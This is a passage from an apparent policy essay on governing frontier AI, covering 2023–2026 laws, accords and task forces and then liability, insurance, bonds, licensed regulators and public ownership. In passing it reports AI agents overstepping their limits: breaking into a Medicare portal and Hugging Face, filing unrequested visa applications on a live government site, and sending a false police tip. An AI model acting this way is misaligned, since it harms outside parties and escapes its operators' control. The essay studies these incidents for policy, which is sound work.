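The Biden administration had also created an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre still tests models with companies' voluntary cooperation, focusing on national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. The administration also gave it the job of opposing foreign rules that officials consider too burdensome for American companies. That job could conflict with its testing work, since a foreign safety rule may be both burdensome and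 useful.

### Laws passed before the accidents

The strongest evidence against the prediction comes from the European Union, which adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act allows the European Commission to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw a model.

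In the trillion-dollar example, safety tests cost the firm $2 billion and save it $500 million, so it gains $1.5 billion by skipping them. If the firm has $50 billion in revenue, the largest European fine is also $1.5 billion. A firm certain to pay that fine would break even by skipping the tests, and any chance of escaping it would make skipping them profitable. An order to withdraw the model is a stronger threat, although it would cost the firm only its European sales.

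American states set much lower penalties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report the most serious safety incidents, but the maximum fine is $1 million. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

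The EU has also retreated. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the delay has little effect on the risk of catastrophe. But it shows how easily a government can postpone a rule before many people have noticed the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

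The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Public anger about such images had grown at the start of the year, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of them. European lawmakers acted within months on this visible harm while postponing duties meant to prevent less visible ones.

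Most frontier AI developers are American, so the AI Act let European politicians impose costs on companies whose staff and owners mostly can't vote in Europe. This may have made the law easier to pass, which would fit public choice theory. But it can't explain California's SB 53, because many of the leading companies are based in that state.

### Testers who can't stop a release

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is the clearest case of a government paying to study a danger before it has caused great harm. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

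The test was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and a set-up error gave the models extra access. Still, the institute found the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models' hacking abilities as "critical". Such outside confirmation is valuable when companies hold most of the information.

The institute is not a regulator. It depends on companies for access to their models and can't forbid a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra before the institute published its findings. Niskanen's theory of growing bureaucracies doesn't fit this case well, since an agency trying to expand would probably seek powers as well as a bigger budget.

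### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control.

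| Layer | Who is responsible | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | The company | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems |
| Internal checks | A team inside the company | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| Outside review | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
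| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord imposes no new legal requirements and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves room for later legislation with the line "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" (quoted in Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

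For a firm that would gain $1.5 billion by skipping tests, a moral obligation helps only if the reputational damage from breaking it would cost the firm at least that much, or if its leaders care about more than money. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might pursue a signatory that publicly and falsely claimed to follow the accord, though this use of the law is untested.

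The accord relies on voluntary promises from companies, as the Biden White House did in 2023. Its requirements for outside audits and a board committee are more specific than most of the 2023 promises. But OpenAI already had a safety committee of directors, and Anthropic already used outside reviewers, so the accord changes little for the two companies whose agents caused many of the known incidents. It may change more for xAI, which had weaker safety policies. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor will face much the same conflict of interest as the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

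The leaders who signed the accord disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. When reporters asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Buchanan and Tullock would not have accepted good character as a reason to trust ministers, and it is no better a reason to trust executives.

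### A bill that one senator could block

Earlier that day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass binding rules. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*, gives the bill's name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call, developers would also have had to:

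- adopt safety plans;
- give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release;
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz objected, so the result doesn't show how many senators supported the bill. Warner presumably expected an objection and may have wanted to put Republicans on record before the November elections.

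Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges". It is reasonable to worry about the losses a state can inflict, which Djankov and colleagues call dictatorship, although a law could let companies appeal against the board's decisions. Cruz also wanted any federal law to deal with the growing number of state laws, and he described AI as a race with China.

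Other senators from both parties wanted mandatory rules. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. But by the end of September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election.

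Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, made the argument from market failure when he asked whether companies heading for the biggest share sales in history would restrain themselves instead of maximising their value. Although he supported acting early, Schatz said the Senate should return to Washington before the election only if AI caused a "catastrophic event", and otherwise take up the issue afterwards.

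### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He had ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. Its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and decide what the federal government should be responsible for.

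The task force's 120-day period began when it adopted its charter on 15 October and ends on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members asked the president's science advisers to study three subjects: cybersecurity and vital infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton may instead let the industry set up its own standards body, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

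The task force has responded fastest to incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. The task force's leaders then told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action," but they announced no penalty for either.

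On 16 October NIST and two federal security agencies published voluntary guidance on AI "control incidents". In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) explains that a control incident occurs when an agent compromises its operator's limits by taking significant actions nobody instructed. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses. The agencies ask companies to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the cause of an incident and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

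California's law is binding, but it is narrower than the voluntary reporting guidance for American companies. It treats a loss of control as reportable only if someone dies or is injured, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A company might therefore not have to report a break-in like the one at Medicare, which exposed a government's data but injured nobody.

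A reporting deadline also works only if somebody notices the incident. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before the company knew, so even a 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have made little difference. Hoefer also points out that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, would help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next accident.

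Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing the reporting system. Anthropic would have to send its most damaging information to an official of a department it is fighting in court. A company that feared such information might be used against it would have a reason to report less.

### Did the incidents change policy?

Australia's government dropped a plan for mandatory AI safeguards in December 2025, preferring to rely on existing laws. The following September it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal, and by November it was planning a crackdown, according to Information Age. The breach did little direct damage, so this response fits the prediction well, although the crackdown is still a plan and not a law. Ministers had known about the general danger when they dropped the safeguards, but they hadn't had to explain an intrusion into a public health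 service.

The Trump administration changed its tone on AI risk more than its approach. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Within three weeks he had signed the accord and announced the task force, and by early November he didn't mind guardrails. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). After the incidents, the administration still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach Vice President JD Vance had praised on the day of the accord (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

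The approaching elections and public unease may explain some of this change. But the accord's promise that models won't hack other systems closely matches what had just gone wrong, which suggests that the incidents at least influenced its contents.

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The governments included Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not list Google, Meta, xAI, the United States or China as signatories. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The governments recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. The signatories also committed to sharing information, reporting incidents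 and setting up early warning systems, but left open whether this needs a new mechanism for cooperation. The declaration sets no penalties.

The table compares the main measures. "Visible harm" means public cases of the kind of harm the measure is meant to prevent.

| Measure | Adopted | After visible harm? | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting order | October 2023 | No | Yes, until January 2025 |
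| EU rules for general-purpose models | 2024 | No | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | No | Yes, from January 2027 |
| EU ban on fake nude images | July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Yes | No |
| Federal guidance on incidents | October 2026 | Yes | No |
| Paris Declaration | November 2026 | Yes | No |

On catastrophic risk, governments have done almost the reverse of what the prediction says. They adopted the binding rules before agents began breaking into other organisations' systems, and all the measures since the break-ins are voluntary. This comparison is slightly unfair to the later measures. The EU adopted the AI Act three years after the European Commission proposed it in 2021, so December is too early to expect a law responding to the events of summer 2026.

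The prediction is therefore wrong as stated, since several governments did act before visible harm. A prediction that governments would take weak precautions slowly, instead of none, would fit the record better. American lawmakers cut the penalties in both state laws before passing or signing them, and Biden's order didn't survive a change of president. Enforcement also seems to need an incident, as California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

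### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied Claude to the US armed forces but wanted assurances that they would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and refused to accept a supplier's restrictions. In early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon.

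The government's security argument is serious. A developer can change its model or refuse to support a use it dislikes, and a commander can't rely on software that might stop working during an operation. In a democracy, elected leaders rather than company executives are also supposed to decide how to fight wars. Anthropic had already named uses it would not support, so officials could argue that refusal was a real danger.

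This argument would also make OpenAI and Google security risks, because every AI company can influence its own models. The Pentagon could also have stopped buying Claude without discouraging other companies from using it. Before the designation, officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on their terms. Amodei pointed out that this threat treated Claude as essential to national security, while the threatened designation treated Anthropic as a danger to it.

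The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI also raises doubts. Within hours of the move against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sam Altman said it included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it had punished Anthropic for requesting. Officials could reply that OpenAI had agreed to lawful uses in general and left the government to interpret the law, whereas Anthropic wanted a veto.

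Two courts reached different conclusions about designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority agreed that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

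The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Officials can have a real security concern and still act partly to punish a critic, and a court may uphold their legal authority without approving of every motive. That combination should worry anyone who wants to give the state more power over AI, because if a genuine risk can justify a designation, officials who want to punish a company will usually be able to find such a risk.

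The US government has also used its buying power to influence the output of AI models. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standard of "ideological neutrality", and singled out ideas about diversity as a threat to it. A government may choose what it buys, and Trump's supporters considered Biden's 2023 order just as political because it pursued equity and civil rights as well as safety. But Trump's order had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and companies that sell to the government have a reason to please whoever wins the next election.

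Some evidence points the other way. Trump's supporters had often attacked Amodei, yet the White House invited him to the September meeting and he signed the accord on the same terms as everyone else. The task force responded to the visa applications by warning all AI companies, not only Anthropic. Judges also examined the Pentagon's conduct, which they could hardly have done so openly if a secret state project had built Claude.

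The prediction that governments will use powers over AI for political ends is therefore partly right about the US federal government, where one court has found retaliation and officials appear to have treated two similar companies differently. The European, British and Californian measures have produced no comparable case. That is only weak evidence that those governments would behave better, because none of them has faced a refusal from a frontier company that its armed forces depended on.

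## What can arrangements between the two fix?

Many proposals for governing frontier AI leave the companies in private hands but give some power over them to someone else, such as a court, an insurer, a licensed inspector or a public shareholder. These arrangements can make a company take more account of the harm it might cause, but whoever runs them will have incentives too.

### Punitive damages before a catastrophe

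Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants AI companies to pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe, because afterward a company would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owed. A dangerous system may cause a smaller accident first, and the victims of that accident can sue. Weil would let the court add punitive damages that reflect the much worse harm the company had risked.

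In the trillion-dollar example, the firm ignores $99 billion of expected harm. Suppose the flaw that could cause the catastrophe also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a small accident first. Damages of $990 billion for that accident would make the firm count the harm in full, since 10 per cent of $990 billion is $99 billion. Much smaller damages would still change its decision. Damages of $40 billion would cancel the $4 billion it expects to gain by releasing the model untested. Damages above $50 billion would stop the release even after the $2 billion tests, assuming the tests halved the chance of both kinds of accident.

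The scheme depends on small accidents coming first. If the chance of a small accident were only 1 per cent, damages would have to be $9.9 trillion, about ten times what the firm is worth, to make the firm account for the full harm.

American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. And a firm that could owe $40 billion if it admitted to a minor accident would have a strong reason to hide it.

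Ball also objects more broadly to governing AI development through lawsuits. Victims receive about half of the money that American courts award for accidents and similar harms, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. A federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries delivers about 85 per cent to victims. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money, who may not be most at fault. Ball accepts that a company should pay if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people, but thinks it should have some protection when customers misuse its products, much as telephone companies aren't liable for fraud by phone.

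### The nuclear precedent

The United States has tried a different solution for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor's owner buys private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to give victims more.

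The pool lets victims of a moderately large accident collect even if the owner at fault has run out of money. It also gives owners a reason to care about each other's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners set up an institute that inspects all their plants.

But the cap protects owners from the cost of the worst accidents. If five AI companies shared a $16 billion cap equally, the firm that caused the $100 trillion disaster would owe $3.2 billion. It might still lose its customers, but liability would no longer put the rest of its $1 trillion at risk. Congress accepted the cap because it wanted a nuclear industry and private insurers would not cover the whole risk. Lawmakers who want to win an AI race might accept a low cap for similar reasons.

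### When insurers make firms more careful

Insurance can make people less careful, because the insurer will pay for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh it. Insurers can charge careless firms more, make them pay part of each loss, inspect their work, refuse to cover them, or pay for safety research. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers, and have encouraged firms to comply superficially or hide information.

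According to the paper, insurers are likely to be most useful against catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the firm's customers, because market pressure is weak there and overconfident founders are especially likely to underestimate the danger. It therefore recommends compulsory cover that excludes routine losses. Lawmakers would also forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, since it would then be insuring itself. Developers that owned an insurer together would help pay for each other's accidents, so they would have a reason to check on each other.

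Premiums alone would do little to change the behaviour of the firm in the trillion-dollar example. If it bought $20 billion of cover against a disaster with a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, a fair premium would be $20 million. The $2 billion tests would halve that chance but save the firm only $10 million in premiums. If the same tests also halved a 10 per cent chance of an ordinary $20 billion accident, the firm would save another $1 billion. Insurance therefore prevents catastrophes mainly by encouraging precautions that also prevent smaller accidents.

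An insurer's refusal would matter much more if the law banned releases without cover, because the firm would then lose the whole $5 billion. But the ban would give the insurer power over a $100 trillion risk when it could lose only $20 billion, or 0.02 per cent of the harm, compared with 1 per cent for the firm. If the developers owned the insurer, they would also have an interest in approving each other's releases.

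### A bond or a shared prize

Tan proposes two ways to slow a race in which both players would suffer from a catastrophe. The first is a private penalty, P, that only the player who deploys an unsafe AI would pay. Because the follower never pays it, P doesn't cancel out of the comparison as the shared loss D does. With S = 0, deploying is better than letting the rival deploy only when

V > [I + (1 − π)·P] / π

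With the earlier numbers (I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 20), a penalty of 40 raises this threshold from 1.25 to 11.25, the level at which deployment benefits the two players together. The penalty has to be twice D because each player bears D.

Tan's other remedy is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize, S. Coming second then hurts less, so there is less reason to rush. The share that raises the threshold to the social level is

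S = (1 − π)·D / [I + 2(1 − π)·D]

which is 4/9, or about 44 per cent. A smaller share does much less. Giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the threshold only to 2.5.

| Remedy | Deploying beats letting the rival deploy when the prize exceeds | The deployer expects to gain when the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Penalty of 10 if the AI is unsafe | 3.75 | 8.75 |
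| Penalty of 40 if the AI is unsafe | 11.25 | 16.25 |
| 44% of the prize for the follower | 11.25 | 11.25 |

Sharing the prize closes the gap between the two private thresholds, so neither player deploys at an expected loss just to beat the other. The penalty leaves a gap, and with a prize of 12, a player facing the penalty of 40 would still deploy at an expected loss of 3.4, because it would lose 4 by letting the rival deploy.

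Tan acknowledges that nobody could pay a penalty of twice the cost of global ruin. Tan proposes that each player post a bond before deployment, and suggests that even a smaller bond would help. But the text and the formula describe different bonds. In the text, a player forfeits the bond if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the formula, the player forfeits the bond only if the AI proves unsafe, which happens 20 per cent of the time.

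The version in the text requires a much smaller bond. A player certain to lose its bond would need to post only 8, not 40, to face the same expected cost. The difference is even larger in the trillion-dollar example, where a firm worth $1 trillion could post the $99 billion bond needed to make up for all the harm it ignores.

A bond of this kind largely solves the judgment-proof problem, but only if the certifier can recognise an unsafe system. An overly lenient certifier would let the firm release an unsafe model and keep its bond. There is also a political risk, because a certifier that took orders from a government could withhold certificates from that government's critics.

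An agreement to share the prize could be hard to enforce. A court can enforce a company's contract to give away part of its profits, but the prize in Tan's model includes military and political dominance, and a state that had won it could refuse to share. If the players did split the prize equally, each would prefer the other to deploy, since only the deployer bears the cost. Both might then wait even when the AI was safe and useful.

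### Licensed private regulators

A certifier could be a private business. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that the government license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The regulators would compete on price and convenience, while the government would set the required outcomes, hold every regulator to the same safety standard and withdraw the licences of those that fell short. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a personal interest in how governments regulate AI.

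For biological weapons, for example, the government would announce a principle, such as requiring high confidence that a model doesn't help terrorists make certain toxins. A panel of experts would then judge which testing firms could provide that confidence, and every frontier developer would have to hire one of them. Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would attract investment and engineers that a public agency couldn't, while elected governments would still decide how much risk was acceptable.

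Ball's version is voluntary and works through legal protection:

- A government commission licenses several private bodies, each of which writes safety standards.
- A developer that chooses to join one must pass its yearly audit.
- In return, the developer can't be sued over accidents and other harms caused by customers who misuse its models.
- The protection doesn't cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, or harm that the developer's own use of a model causes.

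The commission would have few other powers, which Ball hopes would limit political interference. But for catastrophic misuse, the protection could make the firm's incentives worse. In the trillion-dollar example, the firm at least stands to lose everything it owns, but if it were certified and a customer caused the disaster, it might owe nothing. To avoid this, Ball suggests limiting or removing the protection when deaths or damage pass some level, such as $500 million in damage.

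### What stops supervisors from competing to be lenient?

A company that can choose its supervisor may choose the least demanding one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the investments they wanted to sell, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark cite this case and the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings, and blame weak government oversight in both.

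Ball proposes punishing every client of a negligent supervisor. If the commission withdraws a private supervisor's licence, all the developers that supervisor certified lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Careful companies would therefore want to avoid a supervisor known to be lax.

This works only if the commission catches lenient supervisors before a disaster. Suppose the protection is worth $10 billion to a developer, and it would gain $1.5 billion by choosing a lenient supervisor that let it skip the tests. The developer will choose the lenient supervisor unless it sees more than a 15 per cent chance of losing its protection. If the commission acts only after a catastrophe, that chance is 0.1 per cent. And if all the leading developers had joined the same lenient supervisor, the commission might hesitate to withdraw that supervisor's licence, because they would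 all lose their protection at once.

The outcomes that Hadfield and Clark want governments to measure are also hard to measure for catastrophic risk. A government can compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under different private regulators, but it has no such data for catastrophes that have never happened, so a lenient regulator and a strict one would look the same for years. The government would have to test some of the models itself, and would need to hire many of the experts that private regulation was supposed to let it do without.

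There may also be too few developers to support competing regulators. Hadfield and Clark point out that overseeing five or ten regulators is easier than overseeing 1,000 companies, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI. They accept that an industry with two or three developers could hardly support several regulators. A single regulator would remove the competition to be lenient, but it would be easier to capture, and there would be no rival to compare it with.

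### An industry body modelled on FINRA

American brokers have a single supervisor of this kind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The brokerage industry funds this private organisation, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Most brokers must join, and FINRA can fine or expel them.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same approach.

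The government's part in the plan then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. By late September, the three companies were planning to start a body without government oversight by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers remained undecided. Daws reported in October that the White House task force may still allow such a body.

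An industry body could slow the race between companies by setting a common pace, as in Gan's model. Thirty days of testing puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to wait as well. Ball adds that a go-between could let companies share safety information without breaking competition law.

But the three companies can't bind a rival that stays out. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised President Trump against such a body. If a later law made membership compulsory, the founding members could write standards that suited them and burdened newcomers, as Stigler would have predicted.

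The members would also have no financial reason to count harm to outsiders. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members a majority on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that public members can drift from the public's priorities as their own interests change. It recommends that AI companies should not fund the writing of safety standards, though they could help pay for shared testing equipment. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

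Any supervisor also needs legal powers, which Britain's AI Security Institute lacks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the British rules, including access to models, independent checks on safety claims and the power to stop a system.

### Public stakes in AI companies

A government could also own part of an AI company. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 per cent public stake in large AI companies, and in 2026 the press reported talks about federal stakes. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel but agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. A stake on those terms brings in money but gives the government little control.

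If a government fund owned half of the firm in the trillion-dollar example, with full voting rights, it would gain $2.5 billion from the $5 billion release and expect to lose $500 million on its shares. Fund managers whose job was to earn a good return would support the release. But Americans would also bear about $25 billion of the expected harm, so a government that voted in their interests would oppose it. The fund's instructions therefore matter as much as its size. The fund would also need allies on the board, because shareholders don't usually vote on individual products.

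If a public fund owned half of every leading American developer, it would have little reason to care which of them won. It could press them all to slow down, as Gan's common rule does. But it would also profit if they raised their prices together or kept out newcomers, and it would have no control over Chinese developers.

### Owning and regulating the same firm

A government that owns an AI company may be slower to regulate it. If a safety agency blocks the $5 billion release, the government's fund loses $2.5 billion, which a minister may have planned to spend. A fine would partly punish the public, as with the public utilities that Konisky and Teodoro studied. A frontier AI company would also be a much larger source of public money than those utilities. The company's competitors would have reason to doubt that the regulator was treating them fairly.

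The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought it put promotion first. In 1974 Congress split the commission and gave safety regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that owns shares in AI companies could likewise put them in a fund that has no say over safety rules, and give the regulator a separate budget and a leader whom ministers can't easily dismiss. But the same president and Congress would still control both the fund and the regulator, and they would know how much money a strict decision would cost.

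### Nationalisation and its safeguards

Some writers on the left want to go further and nationalise the leading AI companies. They argue that public research and everybody's writing made the technology possible, so a few investors shouldn't own it or decide how to use it. Nationalisation would remove the profit motive and end the race between American companies.

Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, opposes government control of AI, arguing that it would weaken competition and innovation and give the state too much power over a technology that people use for almost everything. Supporters of nationalisation might reply that a few companies already have that power. But the government can punish a company that abuses its power, and if the government runs the only project, nobody of similar strength is left outside it to do the same.

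Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and others have suggested safeguards against the abuse of a state project. Several officials from different institutions would have to approve important decisions. Outside experts would check the models for secret loyalties, and the developers would train the models to refuse to help anyone take power illegally. Congress and the courts would get AI systems as capable as the president's, so they could still hold the president to account.

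In the earlier comparison with four uninspected companies, halving the risk of abuse was enough to make the state project the safer choice. But safeguards are most valuable when the people they restrain can't remove them. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule for AI companies with a signature, and a president could just as easily cancel an executive order that restrained a state project. A law would be harder to remove, and an inspectorate that reported to Congress and could shut the project down would be harder to ignore than a law alone. A government that believed it was in a race with China might still exempt its own project from both, and secrecy would make this hard to notice.

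### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Effect on market failure | Effect on government failure |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | Firms pay for catastrophic risk in advance, if small accidents come first | Courts must guess the chance of a disaster, and firms have more reason to hide accidents |
| Capped liability with a shared pool | Victims of medium-sized accidents get paid, but firms escape the cost of the worst ones | Lawmakers can set a low cap to favour the industry |
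| Compulsory insurance | Firms take more of the precautions that also prevent smaller accidents | Less work for officials, but they must choose an insurer with little at stake in a catastrophe |
| Bond that firms lose if they release without a certificate | Firms face the cost while they can still pay | Industry or politicians may influence the certifier |
| Sharing the prize | Less reason to race | Someone must be strong enough to make the winner pay |
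| Licensed private regulators | Outsiders check the firms, but may compete to be lenient | Officials need fewer staff but must be willing to withdraw licences |
| Voluntary certification | Firms that join accept audits, but lose some fear of lawsuits | A commission with few powers is harder to misuse but may act too late |
| Industry body | Members can slow down together, but still ignore harm to outsiders | Politicians have less influence, and large firms have more |
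| Public stake | A fund that owns part of every firm has less reason to let them race | The government loses money when its regulator is strict |
| State project with safeguards | No profit motive and no race at home | Power is concentrated, rival states may race, and leaders may remove the safeguards |
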